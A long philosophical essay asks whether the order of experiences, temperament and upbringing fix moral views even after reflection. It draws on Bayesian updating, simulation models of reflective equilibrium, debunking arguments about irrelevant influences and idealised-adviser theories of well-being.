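Twin studies don't show how genes could affect a moral view. One likely route is personality, which is partly genetic. In 2009, Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely asked people to imagine a world in which earlier events completely determine every decision, then asked whether someone who does wrong in that world is free and responsible. Extraverts were more likely to say yes. In studies like this, the correlation between extraversion and such judgments has typically been between 0.2 and 0.3. With a correlation of 0.2, the more extraverted of two randomly chosen people would be more willing to hold the wrongdoer responsible about 56% of the time.

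In 2011, Eric Schulz, Cokely and Feltz found that extraversion still predicted judgements about free will among people who scored highly on a test of knowledge about the debate. Philosophical training might have been expected to weaken this link, since philosophers spend years examining arguments on both sides.

In a broader 2021 study, however, David Yaden and Derek Anderson found little or no evidence that personality predicted philosophers' views. They gave 314 professional philosophers psychological questionnaires and asked them 30 philosophical questions. Some other characteristics did predict the answers. Philosophers with more interest in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. Those who had used psychedelics or marijuana were more likely to reject objective moral truths. These links could run in either direction. For example, a philosopher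 who doubts conventional morality may be more willing to try illegal drugs.

Yaden and Anderson's study can rule out strong links between personality and philosophers' views, but it could easily have missed weak ones. Testing five personality traits against 30 views takes 150 tests, so some would look significant by chance unless the threshold for significance was strict enough to allow for that many. With 314 people, such a threshold would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time and one of 0.1 nearly always. The study also didn't put the same questions to non-philosophers for comparison, so it isn't clear whether philosophical training weakens the link, although it doesn't appear to remove it for views on free will.

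Training doesn't bring philosophers to agreement. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of about 1,800 professional philosophers. Consequentialism, deontology (which puts duties and rights first) and virtue ethics (which puts character first) each had between 30% and 40% support. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, while 26% favoured anti-realism.

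Philosophers' views on different questions also tend to cluster. Those who believe in God, for instance, are more likely than others to think that the mind is more than physical and that people have free will of a kind incompatible with determinism. Temperament could produce such clusters, but so could a religious upbringing, a persuasive supervisor or the arguments themselves. A philosopher who accepts consequentialism, for example, has a reason to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, whatever her personality. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

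### Steadier people, lasting disagreements

If stable traits strongly influence moral views, a small event is less likely to change a person's views in the long run. Mara's book may shake her at nineteen, but her views would keep returning to where they were because of the temperament she shares with Ines. This fits the panel studies in which adults' answers mostly varied around a settled view.

But people have different temperaments, so the same influence can keep their moral views apart. If a population's total disagreement is fixed, the more of it comes from stable traits, the less can come from chance. One person's views would then be more similar across two possible lives, but it would be harder to remove differences between people by giving them the same experiences.

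The five-view example can illustrate both effects. Suppose Ines and Mara have a temperament that gives each of their five views independent support of strength 1.5 towards the conventional side. Reading her book still leaves Mara with two conventional views and three utilitarian ones. Without this temperament, all her views then became utilitarian. With it, her view on punishment stays conventional, because the other views push against it with a strength of 1, which is less than 1.5. Her view on charity stays conventional too. The other three views then become conventional, so she agrees with Ines on all five and the book has no lasting effect.

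Suppose a third woman, Tess, starts with the views Ines had at nineteen, but her temperament gives each view the same support towards the utilitarian side. All five of her views become utilitarian without her reading any books. She and Ines then disagree about everything in the table, and reading the same books may not change that.

Even in this example, experience can override temperament. If an upheaval reversed all five of Ines's views at once, each would face a combined push of 2 from the others, which is more than her temperament could resist, so she would stay utilitarian. Real correlations between personality and philosophical views are also much weaker than those in the example. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in people's answers, so an extraversion score is little help in predicting where someone's views will settle. Genes may influence moral views in many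 other ways, but the twin estimates are still consistent with identical twins disagreeing.

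## Whether reflection removes the effects of order

Suppose Ines and Mara have now met all the same facts and arguments, but in a different order. Whether they must end up agreeing depends on how people learn. For some ways of learning, we can prove that order makes no difference, but moral reflection may not work in any of those ways.

### When order can't matter

The standard account of ideal learning is Bayesian updating. A person starts with a prior, the probability she gives a claim before seeing new evidence. When she gets the evidence, she multiplies the odds of the claim by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have. A test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, so a positive result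 is 18 times more likely in someone who has it. The odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%.

Suppose she also takes an independent test, and gets a negative result that is a third as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. Her odds fall from 18:99 to 6:99. If she had taken the tests in the other order, her odds would have fallen to 1:297 and then risen to 18:297, which is the same as 6:99. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so if Ines and Mara start with the same prior, agree about how likely each piece of evidence would be, and forget nothing, they must reach the same probability.

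This covers the factual side of moral disputes, such as whether legalising euthanasia leads to pressure on dying patients, but little of the rest. Someone may learn from the surgeon story what "save the most lives" implies, but an ideal Bayesian would already know this, because she by definition sees every logical consequence of her beliefs. If an experience makes Mara care more about animals, it may not be evidence of anything unless there are moral facts.

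### Evidence that leaves a person unsure

Suppose Mara reads her test result in bad light and is only 80% sure that it is positive. Her probability of having the disease would be 15% if the test were positive and 0.1% if it were negative. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for cases like this is to average the two probabilities, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, which gives about 12%.

If she looks again and is now only 30% sure that the result is positive, Jeffrey's rule gives her about 5%. If the two looks had come in the opposite order, she would have ended at 12%, because the later look replaces the earlier one. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) points out that order can also matter when the two pieces of evidence are about different claims that depend on each other.

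The two sequences don't really contain the same experiences, so this doesn't show that order alone can make rational people disagree. "30% sure" describes Mara's state after the second look, which depends on what she believed beforehand as well as on what she saw. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed describing a look by its strength alone, for example as four times as likely if the test is positive than if it is negative. Strengths multiply, so their order doesn't matter. On the original example, Pearl's method gives a probability of 3% instead of 12%. Jacobs suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits corrections and Pearl's suits additional evidence, but admits that this guidance is vague. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) reports experiments in which treating one kind of uncertain evidence as another sometimes changed the conclusion substantially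 and sometimes hardly at all.

How much order affects Mara depends on whether each experience adds to her reasons or resets her view. A book with a good argument probably adds a reason. A month in hospital might convince her that pain is the worst thing there is, whatever she thought before, and a later experience of the same kind might reset her view again. If so, the most recent of these experiences would have far too much influence on what she believes.

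Sometimes order carries information. Jacobs asks readers what they imagine when they hear that Alice is pregnant and then that Bob visits her, and what they imagine when the sentences are reversed. Many people will take the order of the sentences as a clue to the order of events, and a perfect reasoner might do the same.

### When early experiences count for more than their share

We can represent Mara's view on some question by a number x, her leaning, which runs from -1 to +1. Each experience pulls her towards a value e, and she moves a fraction a of the way there:

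new leaning = x + a(e - x)

The fraction a is her openness. Suppose she starts at 0, and her openness is 0.5 for the first experience and 0.25 for the second. If she has the experience +1 and then -1, she moves to 0.5 and then to 0.125. If Ines has the same experiences in the opposite order, she ends at -0.125, so the two lean in opposite directions.

The second experience shrinks the effect of the first. If the two values of a are a₁ and a₂, the first experience ends up with weight a₁(1 - a₂) and the second with weight a₂. Order matters unless these two weights are equal.

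| Openness, first then second | Weight of first | Weight of second | Result of +1, -1 | Result of -1, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | -0.125 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | -0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, Mara's openness halves between the two experiences, as in the top row, but order has no effect. So the fact that people get harder to move as they age doesn't by itself mean that early accidents have too much influence. Someone who takes a plain average of her experiences has an openness of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, and gives every experience the same weight. Similarly, Tomasik notes in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that a Bayesian who watches the sun rise every day will change her estimate less and less. Early experiences count for more than later ones only if openness falls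 faster than it does for a plain average. If it falls more slowly, or not at all, as in the bottom row, recent experiences count for more.

Whether further reading closes the gap depends on how open Ines and Mara remain. After the two experiences in the top row, they are 0.25 apart. If they then read the same books in the same order and their openness stays at 0.25, the gap shrinks to about 0.014 after ten books. But if their openness keeps halving, to 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, the gap never falls below 0.19, however many books they share. So if the "impressionable years" hypothesis is right about moral views, ordinary reflection late in life might not undo the effect of an early accident of order, whereas under "lifelong openness" it probably would.

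Tomasik mentions a comparison with sledding on fresh snow, where the first runs carve tracks that later runs tend to fall back into. He adds that with an artificial brain we could smooth the snow and start again. Even then, someone would have to choose which experience to give the brain first.

### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

A single leaning is a poor model of reflection, because people revise their judgements and principles together. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned Rawls's method into a set of rules that a computer can follow. The model contains a fixed list of sentences about some topic and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a small set of principles. Three things make a combination of commitments and theory better:

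- **Account:** the theory implies the commitments, and implies little else.
- **Systematicity:** a few principles imply a lot.
- **Faithfulness:** the commitments stay close to the ones she started with.

Each combination's score is a weighted sum of these three. The person first picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then picks the commitments that score best given her theory, and repeats until nothing changes. The end state is a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the theory implies exactly the commitments she holds.

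*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) illustrates this with trolley cases. Someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone implies the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. With Freivogel's chosen weights, the person adopts the principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

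The same person can also reach two different end states from the same starting beliefs. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, someone starts by accepting five sentences. Each of two rival principles implies three of the five, contradicts one, and neither implies nor contradicts the remaining one. The principles are equally good, so the program picks between them at random. The two possible end states agree on only one of the seven sentences in the model and contradict each other on four. Both are full equilibria, so neither is a mistake by the model's standards.

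To find out how common this is, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences. He ran the process from two random starting positions for each set, giving 26,000 cases. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to exactly one. In the other 23%, the same starting position and arguments could lead to different full equilibria, depending on how ties were broken.

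People who started from different positions agreed much less often. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each person had a single possible full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one. Reflection still brought people closer, raising the share of pairs whose positions were logically compatible from 7% to 31%. When Freivogel tried every possible starting position for 30 of the sets of arguments, hundreds of starting positions typically led to about 22 end states. But for every sentence, some end states included it and others included its negation.

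Agreement also depended on what people wanted from a theory. When systematicity had a weight of 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10, 34% of pairs reached the same end state, compared with 15% when the weights were 0.10 and 0.44. Two people who both want a simple theory have fewer theories to choose from and less reason to keep the judgements they disagree on.

However, Freivogel's simulations don't test whether the order of arguments matters. The simulated agents know all the arguments from the start and consider every possible theory at once, so the route can matter only through random tie-breaking. In real life, whatever Mara happened to read that week might break a tie. If order had no other influence, it could affect her end state only in cases like the 23%. But Freivogel expects ties to be more common in real reflection, which can easily involve more than a hundred sentences instead of seven.

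### Meeting cases one at a time

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which a person considers cases one by one. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. The person's principle consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the typical one and still fall under the principle. She also has intuitions about some cases, and when one conflicts with her principle, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change her tolerance or change her typical case.

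Suppose Mara's typical case of wrongdoing is YYYN, and she condemns anything that differs from it in at most one feature. She then meets NYYY, which differs in two features but still strikes her as wrong. She could change her typical case to NYYN or to YYYY. Either would cover NYYY, and nothing about NYYY favours one over the other. When she later meets NNYN, about which she has no intuition, she will condemn it if she chose NYYN and allow it if she chose YYYY.

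Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people. When the people in a group started with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even when they all started with the same principle and the same intuitions, they could reach different equilibria, because small differences in how they resolved conflicts accumulated. They diverged more when they met the cases in different orders. They also diverged more when they had more intuitions, since each one was another chance to make a different choice. They came close to agreement only under very restrictive conditions, such as meeting the cases in the same order and ranking the features in the same way.

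They describe their simplifications as favourable to reaching equilibrium, which is true for each person separately. But one simplification probably exaggerates the effect of order. Once someone in the model has classified a case, she never reconsiders it, so her early verdicts limit all her later principles. In Rawls's method she could go back and change those verdicts. If she regularly reconsidered them, her views might depend much less on which cases she met first.

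The people in this model also never talk to each other. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in their introduction to a collection of papers on reflective equilibrium, describe a later version in which people tell one another how they have classified cases. The more they communicated, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle. Order could still have mattered, because if people follow precedents, the group may agree on whatever its first speakers happened to think.

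### Many end states, or one?

Tomasik expects reflection to have many possible end states. He compares asking what we really want to asking which way a leaf on the pavement really wants to blow. He argues that someone who studies philosophy would settle on different moral views from someone who studies biology or international relations, because each field changes the brain in its own way. Order may matter too, since people can give extra weight to what they hear first or last.

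The example of the three fields mixes differences in order and content, because a philosopher and a biologist have read different books. To test for order alone, we would have them read each other's books and see whether they then agreed. Tomasik doubts that they would if they had already formed their views. He thinks moral views become hard to change at about 25, and he had formed the core of his own by 19. The case of the Hajj pilgrims suggests that older people's views can still change, at least for a while.

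The opposite hope is that moral argument is confluent, a term from computer science meaning that the order of the steps doesn't affect the final result. To work out (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), for example, you can start with either bracket and get 25. If moral argument is like this, an upbringing amounts to hearing some arguments before others, and any bias it causes disappears once you have heard the rest.

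The main difficulty for this view is that an argument can change how a person judges later arguments. Suppose Mara's book persuades her to distrust her gut reactions. When she later hears the surgeon story, she will give her horror little weight. Suppose Ines hears the surgeon story first and decides that gut reactions are the best guide to morality. She will then distrust the book when she reads it. They now know the same things, but each has a reason to dismiss what moved the other. The effect would be stronger if, as *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* suggests, people become more attached to their principles whenever they reach an equilibrium.

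The models don't fully support either side. Bayesian updating and plain averaging are confluent because they give each experience a fixed strength, whatever came before it. The example of the book and the surgeon calls that assumption into question. The simulations show that reflective equilibrium is not confluent in general, since one person can have several end states. But they also show that reflection can reduce hundreds of starting positions to a couple of dozen end states, so a person could not necessarily end up believing anything. Even these results depend on the details of the model. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of Beisbart and colleagues' model and found that its behaviour varied too much with the set-up to allow general conclusions about how well any version performs.

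A person's views might also never settle. A commenter quoted in *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggests that someone who keeps returning to old arguments might wander between several sets of views forever. Neither model could have revealed this, because the process always stops in both. In Beisbart and colleagues' model the score can never fall, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter allow each person to consider a case at most twice.

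There is little direct evidence about people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order effects persisted among philosophers they had told to reflect, but those philosophers spent only minutes on each case. A university could run a better test by randomly assigning the order of topics in an ethics course, so that half the students started with animals and half with punishment. If the two halves still had different views a year after the course, that would count against confluence, at least for the amount of reflection a course involves.

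### Is mathematics a fair comparison?

Mathematicians learn their subject in different orders and still agree about which theorems are true. Tomasik thinks people's moral views might converge if forming them is like understanding mathematics. He thinks they probably won't if it is more like sexual imprinting, in which early experience shapes what someone finds attractive. He adds that people still find many of the same features attractive and share some moral judgements.

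Order doesn't matter in mathematics partly because a valid proof stays valid, whatever a student learns later. Mathematicians also share many judgements about which steps in a proof are acceptable. According to Brun and colleagues, the philosopher Ben Martin argues that some of these judgements are not open to revision, whereas reflective equilibrium allows a person to revise any judgement.

Part of moral reasoning works in the same way. Anyone who accepts the facts of Freivogel's trolley example can check that the principle against killing one to save five conflicts with the judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley. Ines and Mara should agree about that conflict whichever of the two they thought of first. But logic doesn't determine whether they should give up the principle or the judgement, and their histories can affect which they choose.

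Mathematicians face a similar choice about axioms. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line, while in other geometries there are none or many. No proof from the remaining axioms settles which is right, so mathematicians study all the geometries and agree about what follows in each. Ines and Mara can do the same with moral theories while they are only studying them. But a bystander at the switch has to divert the trolley or leave it alone, and she can know what each theory implies without knowing which to do.

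## Whether accidental origins are a reason to doubt a moral view

Suppose Ines and Mara finish reflecting and still disagree about eating animals. Mara works out that they disagree because she read a certain book at nineteen and Ines didn't read it until fifty. Mara could stay just as confident in her view, or she could trust it less. Much of the philosophical discussion of this choice starts from a less vivid example.

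### Cohen's choice of university

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those true because of how the world is ("some bachelors own kettles"). He later noticed that philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction if they had studied at Oxford and reject it if they had studied at Harvard, although both groups knew the same arguments. So he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, which disturbed him.

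A sceptic could turn Mara's discovery into a similar argument:

1. Mara believes that eating animals is wrong, but if she hadn't read the book at nineteen, she would believe that it is fine.
2. The age at which she read the book has no bearing on whether eating animals is wrong.
3. If someone would have believed the opposite but for a fact that has no bearing on the matter, she should give up her belief.
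4. So Mara should give up her belief that eating animals is wrong.

The first premise is often hard to establish for a small event because, as with Singer's lunch with Keshen, something else might soon have had the same effect. The third premise is the weakest. A doctor who trained in 2010 believes that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers. If she had trained in 1950, she would have blamed stress and acid. The date of her training doesn't affect what causes ulcers, but that gives her no reason to doubt her belief, because training later gave her better evidence. Nearly every belief depends on some accident like this, so the third premise would undermine nearly all of them, including the sceptic's belief in the premise itself.

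Origins may still matter. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could count himself lucky that his upbringing led him to it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that if you learned that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with geography. We need a way to distinguish the doctor's case from the hypnosis case.

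### Whether the history adds anything to disagreement

Cohen's worry began when he noticed that other philosophers disagreed with him. According to Vavova, White (2010) argues in *You just believe that because* that this disagreement was Cohen's only reason to worry. White imagines a Harvard with no graduate students, where Cohen has good reason to think that any students it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but only because intelligent, well-trained people would disagree with him. If White is right, Mara learns little from the story of the book, since she already knew that many thoughtful people eat meat.

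Vavova answers that a belief's history can reveal errors even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, universal agreement would not be reassuring. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, also argues that learning where a belief came from can by itself weaken its justification. His example is a theist who learns that her belief in God is due to her religious upbringing.

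Ines is also harder for Mara to dismiss than a stranger who eats meat. Mara can suppose that the stranger knows less than she does or hasn't thought about it carefully, but Ines has the same genes and upbringing and has now read the same books. However, Ines isn't real, and for almost any belief we can imagine someone like us who rejects it. She should worry Mara only if Mara has good reason to think that she could easily have turned out like Ines. That reason comes from Mara's history, so White's account seems to need the history after all.

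### When an influence should worry us

In Vavova's main example, you take part in an experiment and read some data on pet therapy for ill elderly patients. You know nothing about the subject, and you leave convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then email to say that they had first shown half of the participants subliminal messages that made them read the data that way. They can't tell you which half you were in. There is a 50% chance that the messages distorted your reading of the data, so you can't conclude that you were in the other half because the data clearly show that pet therapy works.

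Vavova concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. "Independent" means the reason can't rest on the belief or the arguments for it. "Mistaken" covers being biased or unreliable as well as being wrong. She rejects the stronger rule that you need independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken in order to keep a belief, because nobody could meet that standard for everything they believe. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, so by her principle he should have become less confident. He could have kept his confidence if he had known, for example, that Harvard's teachers were more charismatic and more likely to sway their students.

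The principle applies differently to Mara at different times. While only Mara has read the book, she is like the doctor. If the book accurately describes how farms treat pigs, she knows something relevant that Ines doesn't. Once both have read everything, and only the order differs, she is more like Cohen. Let p be the chance that reading the book at nineteen leads to the right answer about eating animals, and q the chance that reading it at fifty does. The two routes lead to contradictory answers, so p + q can't be more than 1. If Mara has no independent reason to prefer either route, then p = q, so neither can be more than 0.5, and she should be no more than 50% confident in her view.

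People seldom know that order decided their view. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study suggests that about a quarter of the philosophers who accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading about the switch first would have rejected it after the other order. Their follow-up didn't reproduce this result, but suppose it is right, and that one of these philosophers was 90% confident in the doctrine. If there is a one-in-four chance that her view was in effect a coin toss, her confidence should fall to about 80%, which is a real change but no reason to abandon the doctrine.

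In other cases it may be unclear whether an influence was harmful. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence gives someone a reason to investigate the belief but not to give it up. Mara could read the book's best critics, or talk to people who read the critics first.

Vavova imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To judge the distinction independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, and he would have nothing left to judge it with. In that case her principle doesn't require him to revise. But even if a book changed all of Mara's moral views, she would still have her factual beliefs to judge the change with, so a more complete change in her moral outlook need not give her less reason to doubt it. A convert to a cult, for example, can remember that its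 members kept him awake for three days, and he can know what lack of sleep does to people's judgement.

### Experience as evidence and experience as mere cause

White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also his reason for it. But some causes of a belief aren't reasons for it. Mara might learn from her month in hospital what constant pain is like, which bears on how much people should do to prevent it. The month might also leave her anxious and therefore harsher towards criminals, but her anxiety isn't evidence about what criminals deserve.

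Popper and Hänni (2023), in *Moral Experiments*, describe a case that is harder to classify. Your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unflattering new dress. You usually lie in these situations because it seems morally better, but this time you tell the truth. She is a little hurt, thanks you and changes, exactly as you predicted. Even so, you may come away thinking you should tell the truth more often. You learned nothing new about Alice, so if the experience taught you anything, it was about morality.

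Popper and Hänni raise the objection that someone who could predict an experience and its effect on their moral views could have changed their mind beforehand. They reply that physicists could perhaps have worked out special relativity from the evidence they had before the Michelson–Morley experiment, which measured the speed of light, but that it was much easier afterwards. They also think a real case can make people notice considerations they would have left out of an imagined one. For example, someone who has only ever thought about justice may see that mercy matters too.

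There is some evidence that people choose differently in real cases than in imagined ones. Popper and Hänni cite an experiment in which participants could give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others. Those who thought the choice was real were more willing to shock the one mouse than those who only imagined it. But the result doesn't show which group judged better. Popper and Hänni also accept that moral experiments can share a bias, and if they do, ten experiments may teach us little more than one.

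We can use another of Popper and Hänni's examples to quantify the difference between evidence and mere cause. A man thinks there is a 50% chance that animals matter morally. He can let a coin decide whether he will be vegan for life, or he can pay $100 for a class in which he butchers and cooks a chicken. A vegan life is worth 1,000,000 whether or not animals matter. A life of eating meat is worth 0 if they matter and 2,000,000 if they don't. Popper and Hänni assume he will learn the truth from the class. If each dollar counts as one unit of value, the coin is worth 1,000,000 on average and the class 1,499,900.

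But the class might change his mind without teaching him anything. He might become vegan because blood disgusts him, or lose his qualms because people get used to things. If r is the chance that he leaves with the right view, whichever that is, the class is worth:

500,000 + 1,000,000 × r - 100

When r is 1, this gives Popper and Hänni's figure. When r is 0.5, taking the class is equivalent to paying $100 for a coin toss. The experience is good evidence only if r is well above 0.5, and he can't tell what r is from how strongly the class affected him.

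In *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, McGrath (2025) suggests that moral experience is perception assisted by emotion, which might help people to judge correctly. When someone sees a frustrated parent hit a child in a car park, the onlooker's feelings draw attention to what matters and help them to recognise the act as cruel. McGrath also describes Fred, a utilitarian who thinks slavery could be justified if it produced enough happiness. Fred changes his mind after watching *Roots*, a television drama about slavery, but Barney, who can't feel emotion, watches it too and doesn't change his.

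If Fred's feelings helped him to see something true about slavery, then Mara's month in hospital might also have shown her something Ines can't get from a book. But McGrath adds that moral experience could systematically mislead people and still be moral experience, just as colour experience could mislead us about colours. The 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation*, which presents the Ku Klux Klan as heroes, also moved its audiences. Fred has better reason than those viewers to trust his change of mind if *Roots* made him take seriously what slavery was like, because they were reacting to a false picture of black Americans.

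### If there are moral truths, and if there aren't

So far, Mara's worry has assumed that there is a truth about eating animals that she could miss. Vavova makes a similar assumption about Cohen, whose choice of university is a problem if there is a fact of the matter about the distinction. If two kitchen scales give different weights for the same bag of flour, at least one is wrong, and without a reason to prefer either, we should trust neither. If there are moral truths independent of us, Mara and Ines are like the two scales. This counts against Ines's view as much as Mara's, so it gives Mara a reason to be less confident, but not a reason to start eating meat.

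If there are no moral truths, the comparison with scales fails. Mara came to care about animals and Ines didn't, much as two people who grow up in different countries may come to like different food. Popper and Hänni note that an anti-realist could still learn from moral experience, but would see this as learning what he cares about.

Mara could still be mistaken in other ways. The book might have misled her about farms, or her view might conflict with standards she applies elsewhere. Vavova reports that the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield sees Cohen's situation as evidence that he may have made the second kind of mistake, by reasoning inconsistently with his own beliefs and standards. On ideal adviser theories, Mara could also be wrong about what is good for her, but the accident led her into error only if reflection would remove its effect. If equally good reflection could lead her to opposite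 answers, there is no single right answer for her to have missed.

If accidents of experience still shape people's moral views after careful reflection, a realist should therefore conclude that even careful reflection is an unreliable guide to the moral truth. An anti-realist who defines Mara's values as what she would endorse on reflection should instead conclude that there are fewer facts about her values for her to get wrong.

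### Tomasik's defence of arbitrary values

The anti-realist's answer may not satisfy Mara, who thought she had discovered a wrong rather than acquired a taste. Tomasik describes this reaction in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, where he says that people's moral impulses begin to look like personal desires when they imagine having grown up with different views. He recommends keeping the feeling that some things are really wrong, just as someone can still like chocolate after learning that she would have enjoyed elephant dung if her brain were wired differently.

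He also argues that arbitrary origins aren't necessarily a bias to eliminate, because without any genes or personal experiences there would be no "you". This is a good reply to anyone who wants to remove every accidental influence from a person's values, but it doesn't justify keeping any particular one. Mara needs some history to be Mara, but she would still have been herself if she had picked up a different book at nineteen. The argument is stronger if, by fifty, she has built her friendships and work around what she read, because giving up the view might then change her a great deal, however small its cause.

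The argument may also defend too much. Suppose that an animal charity had hypnotised Mara at nineteen, and that she reached fifty with the same views, friends and diet. The hypnosis would be part of the history that made her who she is. If having such a history were enough to justify her values, it would justify them even when they came from hypnosis.

Tomasik asks which experiences should count when we idealise someone's values. He presumes that philosophical arguments are acceptable and brain damage isn't, but he is less sure about psychedelic mushrooms, poignant music and sweeping sermons. He concludes that the choice between ways of idealising is ultimately arbitrary. If so, he has no neutral reason to exclude hypnosis.

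Intending to change someone's view isn't enough to make the influence objectionable. If Keshen had sat next to Singer on purpose, hoping to convert him, Singer could have learned this later and kept his view, because he could check the argument for himself. Mara was hypnotised, so she has no argument to check. One possible test of legitimate influence, then, is whether a person would keep a value after learning exactly how she came to have it. This test works even if there are no moral truths, and it would probably rule out the views that researchers produced by secretly reversing people's answers. But a skilled hypnotist could also make Mara approve of hypnosis, and she would then pass. To prevent this, we would need a test that didn't rely on the values the hypnotist gave her.

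## Extrapolating one person's values when different routes give different answers

The missing test might be to imagine a wiser Mara, who knows about the hypnotist and everything else that bears on her life, and ask what she would want the real Mara to care about. Philosophers first developed theories like this to say what is good for a person, which is a narrower question than what she should value. Both questions raise the same difficulty, because the wiser Mara has to learn things in some order, and the order may affect what she ends up wanting.

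### From desires to advice

The simplest theory is that whatever Mara desires is good for her. It fails when she is misinformed, as when she wants to drink a glass of petrol because she thinks it is gin. In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt looked instead to the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. That solves the petrol case, but Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes another problem. In Shemmer's example, the fully informed version of an uneducated labourer has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. It doesn't follow that tackling a theorem would be good for the actual labourer, who couldn't understand it.

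Peter Railton's version, from 1986, turns the informed self into an adviser. Mara's good is what her informed self would want her to want, given her actual situation. The three theories are:

- **Simple desire theory:** x is good for Mara if she wants x.
- **Brandt:** x is good for Mara if she would want x were she fully informed.
- **Railton:** x is good for Mara if her fully informed self, thinking about Mara as she is now, would want her to want x.

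In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who bases value on desires should improve the desires first. We charge a watch's battery so that the watch shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if things are good for Mara because she desires them, it seems that improving her desires couldn't make them more accurate about what is good for her.

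In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) replies that information lets a person respond to what an option is really like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, though she would love it. Sobel compares the informed self to an ice cream taster who cleans her palate between flavours and tries them in different orders in case one affects the next. The test doesn't assume that one flavour is best whatever the taster thinks.

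The tasting comparison is an answer to Enoch, but it depends on the taster being able to clean her palate between samples. Fifteen years earlier, Sobel (1994) had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable, partly because nobody can clear away the effects of one life before experiencing another.

### Comparing lives from the inside

Suppose Mara's adviser has to compare two lives, one as a nun who enters a convent at eighteen and one as a war reporter. Sobel's argument then goes as follows:

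1. To judge some lives properly, the adviser must experience them, because a description isn't enough.
2. If she lives one after the other, the first affects how she experiences the second. After ten years of war, she can't experience the convent as an eighteen-year-old who has never left her village would.
3. So she needs to forget each life before she begins the next, and remember them all at the end.
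4. But the person who remembers both lives has an outlook that neither the nun nor the reporter had, and she may be unable to judge either life fairly.

Sobel adds that recovering all these memories might drive the adviser mad. Even if she stayed sane, her views would change over time, so there would be many advisers giving different advice. An adviser used to perfect knowledge might also see Mara's ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that Mara would be better off dead.

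One response is to question the first step. Yudkowsky points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want that judgement to count as a reason to give him heroin. In cases like this, having lived a life may make someone a worse judge of it. Anton Tupa gives another reply in a thesis described in *Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Tupa argues that the adviser could know what a life is like without adopting the outlook of the person living it.

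Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests judging a life by how a person feels about it while she is leading it. Then nobody would need to hold both outlooks at once. But if Mara would be content either as a nun or as a reporter, we would still need a way to compare the two kinds of contentment. The suggestion also seems too permissive, because a hypnotist could make her love almost any life while she was leading it.

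Gwern argues that Sobel's objections depend on the adviser never making mistakes. We accept fallible judgement elsewhere, so perhaps we should accept it here. Accepting it helps if the adviser slightly misremembers the convent, but not if two advisers remember everything correctly and still recommend different lives, because on these theories there is no independent right answer that either could have missed.

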